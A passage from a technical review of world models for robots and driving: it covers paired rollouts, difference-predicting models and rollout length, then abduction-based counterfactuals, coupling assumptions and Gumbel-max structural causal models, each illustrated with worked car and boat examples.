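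Meta's newer system still makes a single prediction, but at a larger scale. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained transition functions with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of data from 12 types of robot. The robot received only one photograph, showing the final result. The largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts to grasp an object, 50% of attempts to lift one and 27% of attempts to pick one up and place it elsewhere. The 27% is not directly comparable with the 65% and 80% above, because the robot had intermediate photographs in those tests. π0.5, a model that acts from text instructions, succeeded in 53% of pick-and-place attempts, 5% of grasping attempts and none of the lifting attempts, but its training and instructions differed too much for a fair comparison.

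Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object.

### Why shared draws help

Suppose a planner compares two actions whose scores, X and Y, vary across hidden situations with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. If it runs both actions in the same draw, the variance of the difference is

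Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y) = σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂

where ρ is the correlation between the scores. Averaging over M independent draws divides this by M:

paired: (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / M

If the planner uses separate draws for each action, the two scores are independent and the last term disappears:

unpaired: (σ₁² + σ₂²) / M

Both methods take 2M rollouts and give the same difference on average, so pairing changes only the noise. When the two standard deviations are equal, pairing multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so a planner with ρ = 0.99 needs one hundredth as many rollouts for the same precision. Yang and colleagues prove this result for their planner and expect ρ to approach 1 for similar action sequences in robotic manipulation, because the same mass, friction and disturbances affect both.

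The car example shows how large the saving can be. Suppose the car can brake now or 0.2 s later. If it waits, it travels 3 m first, leaving 22 m for braking instead of 25. If it waits and grip is low, it hits the obstacle at √(15² − 2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 22) = 9.77 m/s.

| Grip | Probability | Impact if the car brakes now | Impact if it brakes 0.2 s later | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | none | none | 0 |
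| 0.3 | 0.3 | 8.82 m/s | 9.77 m/s | 0.95 m/s |

A quantity that equals c with probability 0.3 and zero otherwise has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 × c², or 0.21c². The two impact speeds have variances of 16.3 and 20.1. With separate draws, the variance of their difference is the sum, about 36.4. With shared draws, it is 0.21 × 0.95² = 0.19, using the difference in the last column. Pairing therefore needs about 1/190 as many draws for the same precision.

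The true average difference is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285 m/s. With 20 separate draws for each action, chance differences in the number of slippery roads would make later braking look better about 43% of the time. With 20 shared draws, later braking can never look better, and the two actions would tie only if all 20 draws had high grip, which happens less than 0.1% of the time.

Pairing does not reduce the variance when the planner compares braking with swerving, because the two kinds of crash have independent causes and ρ is therefore zero. If a crash scores 1 and any other outcome scores 0, the variances are 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the variance of the difference is 0.30 with or without pairing. The planner therefore needs 120 draws per action to estimate the 20-percentage-point difference in risk with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

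Pairing can even make an estimate noisier. In the boat example, holding course leaves the boat on its line in still water and 60 m off it in a current, while steering west does the reverse. If the score is the distance from the line, its variance is 900 m² for each action, so the difference between the two scores has a variance of 1,800 m² with separate draws. With shared draws, the difference is either +60 m or −60 m, and its variance doubles to 3,600 m² because whatever helps one action hurts the other.

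Pairing is therefore most useful for choosing between variants of one manoeuvre and less reliable between different manoeuvres. It works best in the final rounds of the cross-entropy method, where all the candidates resemble each other.

The planner in Yang and colleagues' WhatIf uses paired scores that compare each candidate with a baseline, the current plan shifted forward by one step. A candidate's score is its average advantage over the baseline minus a penalty for disagreement among several copies of the model. The planner rejects candidates that exceed a limit on the probability of harm. The baseline has an advantage of zero in every draw, so it always stays within the limit, and the planner can use it if it rejects every other candidate.

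WhatIf also uses its graph of contacts to reduce computation. For any object that neither plan can affect, the planner copies the trajectory from the baseline rollout instead of recomputing it. The planned experiments include a comparison of ranking accuracy with shared and separate draws.

### Which model errors cancel

More draws reduce random noise, but they do not correct a model that is wrong about the physics. Shared draws can remove part of this error as well. For an action a in hidden situation e, Yang and colleagues write the model's score as

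Ĵ(e, a) = J(e, a) + ε₀(e) + ε₁(e, a)

where J is the true score, ε₀ is an error that is the same for every action, and ε₁ is an error that depends on the action. Subtracting the score of the baseline action b in the same situation gives

Ĵ(e, a) − Ĵ(e, b) = J(e, a) − J(e, b) + ε₁(e, a) − ε₁(e, b)

The common error ε₀ cancels out. The planner will rank the two actions correctly if their true average scores differ by more than the average of ε₁(e, a) − ε₁(e, b). A model that mispredicts the motion of a distant truck can therefore still rank two ways of braking correctly, provided the truck moves the same way in both rollouts.

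Errors with a common cause may not cancel completely. Suppose the car's model sets the low grip value to 0.25 instead of 0.3. It then predicts impacts of 10.12 m/s for braking now and 10.82 m/s for braking later, overestimating the first by 1.30 m/s and the second by 1.05 m/s. Most of the error cancels when the two predictions are compared, and the model still ranks the actions correctly, but it predicts a difference of 0.70 m/s instead of 0.95 m/s.

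Grip affects only the result of braking in this example, so an error about grip does not cancel when braking is compared with swerving. A model that wrongly predicted that the car would stop in time at low grip would put the crash risk at 0% for braking and 10% for swerving, and so choose braking, the worse action. Adding draws would only make it more confident. A search over many candidates also tends to select actions that ε₁ makes look better than they are.

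### Predicting only the difference

A model might not need to predict the parts of the future that are the same under every candidate action, if they have no effect on the choice. A model that predicts the whole future may use much of its capacity on such parts, including weather and background movement. Chen, Wang and Li (2026), in *Counterfactual Quotient Models*, trained a model to predict only how each action's outcome differs from the average over all candidate actions.

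The training data came from a simulator whose state was copied once for each candidate first action. The copies ran for 12 steps with the same random numbers and the same later actions, and the copies' average outcome was subtracted from each result. If two outcomes are C + Eₐ and C + E_b, where C is the shared part, C cancels exactly in every training example. With separate random numbers, C would instead add 2Var(C) to the variance of the difference between the two outcomes.

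The experiments used four simulated bodies: a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm called Reacher, a running cheetah and a walker. Chen and colleagues added 64 randomly drifting quantities that no action could influence, and mixed them into every observation so that the model could not exclude them by ignoring a few inputs. They compared the model with a conventional world model of the same size and with a model that directly predicted the value of each action for a given reward. The table shows how often each model picked the best first action for rewards not seen in training.

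| Body | Difference model | World model | Direct value model | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 99.98% | 25.2% | 99.0% | 33.3% |
| Reacher | 95.5% | 26.0% | 85.3% | 20% |
| Cheetah | 64.1% | 26.9% | 61.2% | 20% |
| Walker | 31.3% | 29.9% | 26.7% | 20% |

For Reacher, the world model's error in predicting the effect of an action was 1.04, on a scale where a model that always predicted no effect would score 1. The difference model's error was 0.04. The world model had learned a little about the drifting quantities and almost nothing about the effect of choosing one action over another. For the walker, whose frequent contacts with the ground make its motion harder to predict, the difference model's error was also above 1. It was slightly more accurate than the world model, but this could be due to chance.

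The additional quantities made the task especially hard for a conventional model, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary robot data. The direct value model did nearly as well on two of the four bodies. The test covered only the first action, and later actions were random, so the results do not show that the model can make the cheetah run.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if the predicted advantage of every action is within ε of the true one, the chosen action is at most 2ε worse than the best. In the worst case, the model underestimates the best action's advantage by ε and overestimates the chosen action's by ε.

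The main obstacle to using this method on a physical robot is the training data, because nobody can return a real robot and its surroundings to exactly the same state and repeat the same disturbances. A learned world model could supply approximate copies of the situation, but its errors would enter the training data. Chen and colleagues derive a version of the method that learns from ordinary recordings, but they have not tested it.

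A difference model also discards information that matters for safety. If the car will crash whatever it does, all its actions have similar outcomes, so the predicted differences are close to zero, just as they are on an empty road where every action is safe. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that safety monitoring may need the discarded information. To warn its passengers or call for help, a car needs to predict the crash itself, even if no action can prevent it.

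### How far ahead to simulate

A rollout has to be long enough to include the events that distinguish the actions. If the car brakes immediately at low grip, it hits the obstacle after 2.1 s. A planner that simulates only one second ahead predicts no collision for any action, so the collision penalty does not favor braking.

Short rollouts also fail when the machine has to move away from its goal before reaching it. If an obstacle blocks the direct path, the first step around it may increase the distance to the goal, and a planner that looks only one step ahead will keep pushing towards the obstacle. But longer rollouts accumulate prediction errors, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length. With ten options at each step, there are 100 two-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences.

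Zholus and colleagues tested models of different sizes in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm had to reach around a large appliance. When training included only two-step rollouts, larger models were not reliably better, and one with 300 million parameters did better than one with 1 billion. They then repeated the last phase of training with ten-step rollouts and higher-resolution images. Performance now rose steadily with computation, although models with fewer than 300 million parameters still left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the appliance. Because they made both changes at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from the longer rollouts.

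The planner must also decide how much of a plan to execute before observing the scene again. V-JEPA 2-AC executes one action and then replans. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) uses the same kind of latent distance score but executes the whole optimised sequence before replanning. This reduces computation, but the machine relies on its predictions for longer without checking them.

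The best simulation length can also differ from one situation to the next. In *RISE*, Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) developed a driving system that decides after each simulated second whether to simulate another, up to three or four seconds depending on the dataset. The model simulates one future and passes it to a planner, which then proposes six trajectories. Unlike the procedure at the start of this section, the system does not run each candidate through the same hidden situations.

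To train the stopping rule, Lu and colleagues ran the planner after every possible number of steps and recorded its score q and the computing cost c. After h steps, continuing is worthwhile if, for some larger number of steps j,

(q_j − q_h) − λ(c_j − c_h) > 0

where λ sets the price of computation. On the road, the system does not know these scores in advance, so it estimates the possible gain from what it has simulated so far.

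The full system scored 90.8 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark based on recorded driving, with an average of 2.4 simulated steps. The score combines safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort. Without the stopping rule, the system scored 89.8. Stopping at random gave 89.5, and stopping when consecutive latent states became similar gave 89.7 despite using more steps, 2.98 on average. A latent state can evidently stop changing much before the planner has enough information, or keep changing in ways that are irrelevant to the plan.

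Lu and colleagues also sorted the scenes by the number of steps that gave the best score. In 1,248 scenes it was best not to simulate, and simulating four steps lowered the group's average score from 89.9 to 88.4. In 2,180 scenes four steps were best, and raised the average from 88.5 to 91.1. These differences probably overstate the effect, because the groups were formed after the scores were known. Even if the number of steps made only a random difference, each group would do best at the number that defined it. The one-point gain from the stopping rule is better evidence that the number of steps should vary.

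A longer rollout helps only if the system recognises the dangers in it. Driving logs contain few accidents, so Lu and colleagues generated videos of accidents from real scenes and had people check them. The system ranked dangerous scenes above safe ones about half the time, no better than chance, when trained without these videos, and 93% to 96% of the time when trained with them. But the test videos came from the same generator as the training videos, so the system may have learned partly to recognise how that generator depicts accidents.

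## Asking what another action would have done after the outcome is known

After the car has braked and hit the obstacle at 8.8 m/s, an investigator can ask what would have happened if it had swerved instead, on the same road and in the same traffic.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, set out the standard procedure in three steps:

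1. Abduction: infer the hidden situation from everything observed, including the outcome.
2. Action: replace the policy equation with the alternative action a'.
3. Prediction: run the modified model on the hidden situations that remain possible, weighted by their updated probabilities.

For an observed history h, action a and outcome s', this gives

P(outcome under a' | h, a, s') = Σₑ P(outcome | h, a', e) P(e | h, a, s')

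Bayes' rule updates the weights by multiplying the earlier probability of each hidden situation by the probability that it would have produced the observed outcome, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. An interventional prediction uses P(e | h) as the weight instead.

In the car example, the impact rules out the first two rows of the table. The other two had a combined probability of 0.30, so dividing each by 0.30 makes them sum to 1.

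| Grip | Next lane | Probability before braking | Probability after the impact | If the car had swerved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | free | 0.63 | 0 | no crash |
| 0.8 | occupied | 0.07 | 0 | crash |
| 0.3 | free | 0.27 | 0.9 | no crash |
| 0.3 | occupied | 0.03 | 0.1 | crash |

There is therefore a 0.9 probability that swerving would have avoided a crash. The planner would have given the same figure before the event, because braking gives no information about the next lane. Other answers change once the outcome is known. The probability that braking 0.2 s later would lead to an impact at 9.8 m/s was 30% before the event and is 100% after it.

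Real outcomes rarely identify the hidden situation so exactly. If grip could take any value, the investigator would calculate it from the impact speed v as (15² − v²) / (2 × 9.81 × 25), which gives 0.30 for 8.8 m/s. If the measured speed could be up to 1 m/s too high or too low, grip could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.33. Abduction then returns a range of hidden situations, and the prediction step has to run the alternative action in all of them.

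### A bad choice or bad luck

Abduction helps to distinguish a bad choice from bad luck only when its result is considered together with the risks the planner faced beforehand. When the car braked and crashed, braking had carried a 30% risk of a crash and swerving a 10% risk. Swerving would probably have avoided this crash too, though there is a 10% chance that the next lane was occupied and the car would have crashed either way. If all crashes count equally, braking was a bad choice by both measures.

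Suppose the car had swerved and hit a hidden vehicle. The next lane must have been occupied, and grip is still high with probability 0.7, so braking would have avoided the crash with probability 0.7. Swerving was nevertheless the better choice given the information available, and the car should choose it again if it has no better information next time. A learner that switched to braking because of this one crash would triple its risk of crashing.

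A policy should change when hindsight shows that the machine could have used a cue it ignored. Buesing and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who accepts the better-paid of two jobs despite an awkward feeling during the interview. After learning more about both companies, she concludes that the other job was better and that she could have known this from the interview. Similarly, if the car's wheels had slipped shortly before it braked, a policy that ignored the slip would need to change.

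Abduction can also lead to the wrong cause. If the brakes may engage late, an impact at 8.8 m/s is consistent either with a grip of 0.3 and prompt braking or with a grip of 0.8 and brakes that engaged about one second late. An investigator who settled on late braking would conclude that prompt braking would have stopped the car, although the car may have braked promptly on a slippery road. Buesing and colleagues warn of this kind of error, in which attributing a bad outcome to the machine's actions instead of its surroundings makes a model too optimistic about the alternatives. A fuller recording can distinguish the two cases here, because the car would have slowed by 2.9 m/s per second on the slippery road but by 7.8 at high grip.

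### What carries over to a retry

A retry has not happened yet, so predicting its result is an interventional question, with the failed attempt now part of the history. This prediction requires the result of abduction, but the planner does not have to compute what the other action would have done the first time.

The planner needs to know which parts of the hidden situation will persist. Lasting properties such as friction and mass carry over, so it should draw them from their updated probabilities. Passing disturbances are over, so it should draw new ones from their original distribution.

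Suppose a second car reaches the same obstacle a few minutes later and receives what the first car learned. The road surface is the same, but the traffic has changed.

| What happened to the first car | Second car's crash risk if it brakes | Second car's crash risk if it swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Braked and hit the obstacle | 100% | 10% |
| Swerved and hit a hidden vehicle | 30% | 10% |

A planner that carried everything over would get the second row wrong. It would assume the hidden vehicle was still there, put the risk of swerving at 100% and choose to brake. A planner that carried nothing over would get the first row wrong, because it would put the risk of braking at 30% on a road where braking is certain to fail. The type of object does not determine what persists, since a parked vehicle would still be in the next lane and a patch of ice might melt.

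Often a single error has both a lasting and a passing cause. Suppose a robot slides a box towards a mark and the box stops 6 cm short. Misjudged friction typically causes an error of about 4 cm, which will recur, and an uneven release causes an error of about 2 cm, which will not. If these are the standard deviations of two independent normal distributions centred on zero, the best estimate of the lasting part is

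6 × 4² / (4² + 2²) = 4.8 cm

If the robot had aimed 6 cm further on the first attempt, the box would have stopped on the mark, assuming the error does not depend on the aim. On the retry, the robot should aim only 4.8 cm further, because correcting by the full 6 cm would overshoot by 1.2 cm on average. Even then, the second attempt will typically miss by about 2.7 cm, because the friction estimate is still uncertain and the next release will have a new error.

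Buesing and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, a simulation's results are still right on average over many episodes when it draws some noise variables from the distribution inferred from a logged episode and the rest from their original distribution. They used this to keep the inferred surroundings while redrawing the randomness in the policy, and did not test it on retries.

### Learning from logged episodes

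Reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns a policy from rewards, can apply the three steps to whole episodes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) traces this approach to Buesing and colleagues at DeepMind. Their algorithm, Counterfactually-Guided Policy Search, starts from recorded episodes instead of inventing situations. For each episode, it infers the hidden situation, or "scenario", and simulates what a different policy would have done there. The average simulated return estimates the new policy's value. To improve the policy, the algorithm trains it to imitate the simulated trajectories, giving exponentially more weight to those with higher returns.

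They prove that this estimate is unbiased if the model is correct. The reason is that the updated probabilities, averaged over all the outcomes that could have occurred, equal the original ones:

Σ P(e | outcome) P(outcome) = P(e)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. With a correct model, therefore, inferring situations from logs gives the same answer on average as drawing them from the model. The method is useful when the model gets the physics right but misjudges how common each situation is.

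In the car example, suppose grip is low on half of all drives, but the model assumes 30%. If it simulates braking 0.2 s later without using logs, it predicts an average impact speed of 0.3 × 9.8 = 2.9 m/s. If it first infers grip from logs of 100 drives on which cars braked at once, about 50 of which ended in an impact, it infers low grip in those 50 and predicts the correct average, 0.5 × 9.8 = 4.9 m/s. Logs of cars that swerved would not help, because the result of swerving gives no information about grip, so the model would keep its 30% estimate. Logs would not correct errors in the model's physics either, because it uses the same physics to infer the situation and to predict the alternative.

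Buesing and colleagues tested the method on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their version had three boxes on a 10-by-10 grid and lasted 50 steps. At every step, each tile away from the player had a 90% chance of appearing empty, whatever it contained. A given wall tile therefore had a 41% chance of appearing at least once in 5 observations and a 99.5% chance in 50.

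The hidden situation was the starting layout. The algorithm received the true rules of movement and had to learn only how to infer layouts. During training, the inference network also had access to the true layouts, which would not be available for most physical systems.

The first experiment used episodes of random play to estimate the value of three other policies, ranging from nearly perfect to nearly random. Without logged data, the model often produced layouts that were malformed or unsolvable, and its estimates had large errors. The error fell as the model received more steps of each episode, and full episodes gave accurate estimates. Importance sampling, a standard method that reweights logged episodes instead of simulating new ones, had a relative error above 0.8 for all three policies because random play differed too much from them.

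In the second experiment, the algorithm simulated ten alternative trajectories for each logged episode and used them to train a policy. This policy outperformed one trained on layouts invented from scratch and one trained on layouts inferred from only the first observation. It also outperformed a policy trained without a model on the same amount of data, though that training did not have the advantage of using the rules.

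The experiments support hindsight inference in a favourable case. Movement in Sokoban is deterministic, so once the model has inferred the layout, it has no passing disturbances left to infer. A robot would usually also have to learn its physics from data. Buesing and colleagues say accurate inference is probably their most restrictive assumption, and they leave open whether a model can learn it without access to the true values of the hidden variables.

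They also cite Guided Policy Search, a 2013 method, as earlier evidence. They show that one version of it is a special case of their own method, for systems whose full state is observable and whose motion is approximately linear at each step. This version infers the hidden influences on each step from the states before and after it, then improves the policy under those influences.

### Replaying a drive with a different action

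Driving world models work with video rather than a small, exact state like Sokoban's. Zhang and colleagues tested whether two of these models could answer same-event questions. A recording of a real drive shows only the action that was taken, so they used CARLA, a driving simulator that can run the same scene repeatedly.

They created 72 placements, each with a starting position for the car that carries the camera and for one other vehicle. From these they made 186 cases. In 60, the other vehicle emerges from a side street, in 45 it cuts in ahead, and in 81 it is already ahead and brakes. They ran the simulator three times for each case:

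- The factual run shows the car's original motion, with the event.
- The replay shows a different motion, with the same event. The car covers 1.6 times its original distance in each frame, 0.4 times that distance, or stops dead.
- The event-free run shows the same different motion as the replay, but the other vehicle never emerges, cuts in or brakes.

All three runs share the first 1.5 seconds and then continue for one more second. The world model receives the shared footage and the new trajectory, and predicts the last second.

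To score a predicted video Y, they compared it with the replay R and the event-free run N. An image encoder called DINOv2 turns each frame into a list of numbers, and sim(Y, R) is the average cosine similarity between matching frames. The prediction's preference for the replay is

Δ(Y) = sim(Y, R) − sim(Y, N)

and the recovered fraction rescales this preference:

recovered fraction = (Δ(Y) − Δ(N)) / (Δ(R) − Δ(N))

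A video identical to the replay scores 1, and one identical to the event-free run scores 0. Suppose the two references have a similarity of 0.90, so that Δ(R) = 0.10 and Δ(N) = −0.10. A prediction with a similarity of 0.93 to the replay and 0.95 to the event-free run has a preference of −0.02 and scores 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4. A poor video that resembled both references equally would score 0.5, so the score is not the share of events that the model reproduced.

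Zhang and colleagues then gave the models the missing evidence. Their method estimates the distance to each visible point in the factual recording and works out where that point would appear from the car's new position. The world model fills in the areas the recording does not cover. The method requires no further training. The table shows the recovered fractions for Vista, a diffusion model, and DrivingWorld, which generates video piece by piece.

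| Event | Vista, direct | Vista, with evidence | DrivingWorld, direct | DrivingWorld, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle emerges from side street | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| All cases | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

Direct predictions generally resembled the event-free run more than the replay. In Zhang and colleagues' side-street example, neither Vista nor DrivingWorld showed the vehicle. In their cut-in example, Vista removed the vehicle and DrivingWorld left it in its original lane. The side-street cases are the cleanest test because the event first becomes visible after the shared footage ends.

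The cases in which the vehicle ahead brakes serve as a control. They are confounded in a looser sense than logged data, because the camera car's own motion can change the image in the same way as the braking. If the camera car accelerates, it gets closer to the vehicle ahead, which looks larger whether or not it has braked. A model that has only followed the new trajectory can therefore appear to have predicted the braking. The replay and the event-free run are also most alike in these cases, so the denominator of the recovered fraction is small and slight differences between images change the fraction more. Because these cases make up 44% of the benchmark, the side-street results are more informative than the overall averages.

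Most of the improvement came from moving the recorded pixels. When Zhang and colleagues moved the pixels and filled the gaps with the unchanged direct prediction, the scores reached 0.68 and 0.67. Letting the world model complete the scene mainly made the video look better. The experiment therefore shows that direct prediction lacked evidence about the event, but it does not show that the world models can perform abduction themselves.

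The recovered fraction is also a weak test of whether the generated video shows the same event. In the single-frame version of the method, evidence from a different case with a similar event still scored 0.62 and 0.64, close to the 0.66 and 0.67 for evidence from the correct case. A separate measure of visual difference did distinguish the two cases. It rose from 0.225 with the correct evidence to 0.564 with the wrong evidence for Vista, and from 0.261 to 0.556 for DrivingWorld. An investigator would need both measures, because a video of a similar car pulling out of a similar street could have a high recovered fraction.

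Other road users in the benchmark follow a fixed script and do not react to the camera car. Zhang and colleagues justify this by the short horizon, since drivers take about a second to perceive and respond to a change. Over a longer period, a pedestrian who would have stopped if the car had slowed would keep walking in the transported footage. In real traffic, abduction would have to recover how other road users would have responded to an action the car never took, as well as how they moved, which is all the scripted benchmark requires.

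The alternatives also changed only the car's speed along its original path, so the benchmark doesn't compare, for example, braking with swerving. Both models ran on simulator images unlike those in their training data, which may have lowered their scores.

### What developers claim

Zhang and colleagues quote two broad claims about counterfactual prediction. Vista's developers claimed a "counterfactual reasoning ability", and Drive-WM's developers wrote that their model "can generate counterfactual events". Vista's direct prediction scored 0.29 on the side-street cases, though its videos may still be useful to a planner.

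Waymo (2026) made a similar claim in February when it announced the Waymo World Model, a driving simulator built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. According to the company, engineers can change how the car drives and simulate "what if" events, for example to see whether it could have safely driven on where it yielded. They can also replay a recorded drive along a new route. Waymo argues that methods that only reconstruct the recorded scene break down when the new route differs too much from the original, while its model keeps the scene realistic and consistent.

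The announcement gives no accuracy figures for these simulations. Their realism does not show that they are accurate, since the direct predictions in the CARLA study were also fluent videos. But Zhang and colleagues did not test Waymo's model, and Waymo does not say how much of the original recording its model uses after the new drive departs from the old one. If the model uses all of it, it has the evidence that Vista and DrivingWorld lacked.

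It would still be hard to tell whether the car in Waymo's example could safely have driven on. That depends on whether the other driver would have slowed down, and the recording shows only what that driver did when the car yielded. Engineers can set how other road users behave in the simulator, but the answer then depends on the reaction they choose.

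## Why data leave the same-event answer open, and which assumptions settle it

Thousands of similar recordings would not settle what the other driver in Waymo's example would have done. They could show how often drivers slow down when a car yields and how often they slow down when it drives on, but each encounter shows the response to only one of these actions. To determine what a particular driver would have done, an investigator also needs a coupling, a rule for matching outcomes under one action with outcomes of the same event under another.

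### The argument

Suppose the data are ideal, with no confounding and unlimited records of every action. They still leave the same-event answer open, for the following reasons:

1. Each event shows the outcome of only one action.
2. The records therefore determine the distribution of outcomes under each action, and the average difference between actions, but nothing more.
3. Many couplings are consistent with the same distributions.
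4. So no amount of such data can show which coupling is right.

An example from *Counterfactual World Models* illustrates the third point. Let U be a hidden number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and let action a produce the outcome Y(a) = U. The alternative a' produces Y(a') = U in one possible world and Y(a') = 1 − U in another. Since 1 − U is also uniform between 0 and 1, both actions have the same distribution of outcomes in both worlds, and randomised trials of each action, however many, can't distinguish the worlds. But if a produced 0.9, a' would have produced 0.9 in the first world and 0.1 in the second.

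The average effect of switching actions is zero in both worlds. In the first, switching never changes anything, while in the second it can raise or lower the outcome by almost 1. Yang and colleagues prove the same point with a Gaussian variable and note that regret over a past action also depends on the coupling.

In the car example, the data would give a crash risk of 30% for braking and 10% for swerving. Let q be the share of events in which swerving would crash and braking would not. The two risks then determine the rest of the table:

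| | Swerving would crash | Swerving would not crash | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking would crash | 10% − q | 20% + q | 30% |
| Braking would not crash | q | 70% − q | 70% |
| Total | 10% | 90% | 100% |

No entry can be negative, so q can be anything from 0 to 10%. It would be 0 if hidden vehicles occupied the next lane only on slippery roads, and 10% if they did so only on roads with good grip. Assuming that grip and traffic are independent, as in the example, gives q = 0.7 × 0.1 = 7%.

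The answers in hindsight also depend on q. If the car swerved and crashed, the probability that braking would have avoided the crash is q divided by 10%. The two crash risks alone allow any value from 0 to 100%, and the earlier figure of 70% relied on independence. If the car braked and crashed, the probability that swerving would have avoided the crash is (20% + q) / 30%. This lies between 67% and 100%, so the two crash risks alone are enough to conclude that swerving would probably have helped.

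Engineers could check the independence assumption by measuring grip and traffic together on many roads. Unlike the earlier data, these measurements would record the hidden situation itself. The coupling is open only to the extent that outcomes still depend on chance after accounting for everything recorded. If grip and traffic were both known, the physics would determine the outcome of each action, so no assumption about the coupling would be needed.

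### Why a better generative model does not help

A generative model turns random noise into possible outcomes. After an event, it may be able to infer the noise from the outcome, then use the same noise to predict the outcome of another action. The result depends on how the model happens to label its noise, even though the procedure resembles abduction.

Suppose a model of a boat draws n from a standard normal distribution. In this model, holding course leaves the boat 10n metres east of its line, and steering west leaves it 10n − 60 metres east. A second model is the same except that steering west leaves the boat −10n − 60 metres east. Since n and −n are equally likely, the two models give the same distribution of positions for each action. If the boat held its course and ended up 15 metres east, n must be 1.5 in both models. Steering west would then have left it 45 metres west of its line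 according to the first model, but 75 metres west according to the second.

*Counterfactual World Models* proves this for any model in which noise and outcomes correspond one to one. A modeller can relabel the noise separately for each action, by any rule that preserves its distribution, without changing any prediction about recorded data. This can change the counterfactuals unless the relabelling is the same for every action. A model's likelihood, its calibration and the realism of its videos therefore provide no evidence about the coupling. The same problem affects diffusion models and other generators trained only on ordinary recordings.

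Yang and colleagues add a training step intended to make the inferred situation independent of the action. Their model predicts the outcome of an alternative action, infers the hidden situation from that prediction, and then must recover the original outcome. This step can catch a model that loses information, but both boat models would pass. The second goes from 15 m east to 75 m west, infers n = 1.5 again and returns to 15 m east. Any model with a one-to-one correspondence between noise and outcome under each action also passes, however it labels the noise. Their assumption that the hidden variables represent the same mass, friction and disturbance under every action could settle the coupling.

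### Replaying a simulator

In a simulator, engineers can restore the starting state, keep the same disturbance and run a different action. This gives a definite answer, but only for the simulator's version of the physics. Whether that answer applies to the real event depends on what the stored disturbance represents.

Reusing a physical disturbance such as a water current has a clear meaning. But a simulator may instead decide crashes with an arbitrary number e between 0 and 1. If the programmer writes "crash if e is below 0.3" for braking and "crash if e is below 0.1" for swerving, using the same e for both actions gives q = 0, because every number below 0.1 is also below 0.3. If the swerving rule were instead "crash if e is above 0.9", q would be 10%. Both programs have the correct crash risks but give different values of q, so running two actions with the same random seed does not guarantee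 a meaningful comparison.

Engineers can test many parts of a simulator separately, such as its formula for stopping distance at a known grip. They can sometimes run paired trials on a physical machine instead. If a motor has a constant fault, they can return the machine to its starting position and try a second action under the same fault, but they can't do this with a gust that has passed.

### Assuming that events keep their rank

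Another approach is to assume that a single hidden number pushes the outcome in the same direction under every action, so an event keeps its rank. If the boat drifted further east than in 90% of events when it held its course, it would also have drifted further east than in 90% of events had it steered. Under this assumption, called rank preservation, Y(a') = U rather than Y(a') = 1 − U.

For outcomes with only two values, the corresponding assumption is monotonicity. If swerving has the lower crash risk overall, monotonicity implies that swerving never causes a crash that braking would have avoided, so q = 0. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) describes monotonicity as plausible but untestable.

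Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on the actions. It makes sense for braking now and braking 0.2 s later, because grip determines the outcome of both. Independence would be a poor assumption here. Each action has a 30% crash risk, so independence would imply that in 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of events the car crashes if it brakes now but not if it brakes later, which never happens in the example. Monotonicity fails for braking and swerving, because a hidden vehicle makes swerving dangerous on roads where braking would work.

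### Gumbel-max models

Rank preservation needs outcomes that have a natural order. Oberst and Sontag wanted a rule for outcomes without one, such as the possible next states of a patient. They illustrate the difficulty with four outcomes whose probabilities change with the action:

| Outcome | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
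| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A program could choose an outcome by laying the four probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and drawing a random point on it. Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the point lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that interval belongs to outcome 3 if the program orders the outcomes 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if it orders them 1, 2, 4, 3. The order is arbitrary and doesn't affect the probabilities, but it determines the counterfactual outcome.

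Outcome 3 is a strange answer because the alternative action makes it less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability, under which the observed outcome i can change to outcome j only if the alternative action multiplies the probability of j by a larger factor than the probability of i. This rules out outcome 3 in the table but allows outcome 4.

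Their Gumbel-max model satisfies the condition. For each outcome j, it draws a random number gⱼ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and selects the outcome with the largest value of

log pⱼ + gⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability of the outcome. This reproduces the original probabilities exactly. After an event, the method draws sets of numbers gⱼ that would have produced the observed outcome, keeps them fixed and substitutes the probabilities under the alternative action.

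With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, so a Gumbel-max model in which the car's only outcomes are "crash" and "no crash" gives q = 0. If the modeller splits "crash" into hitting the obstacle and hitting a vehicle, q becomes 5%, although the crash risks have not changed. The result depends on how finely the modeller divides the outcomes, and neither value matches the 7% built into the example.

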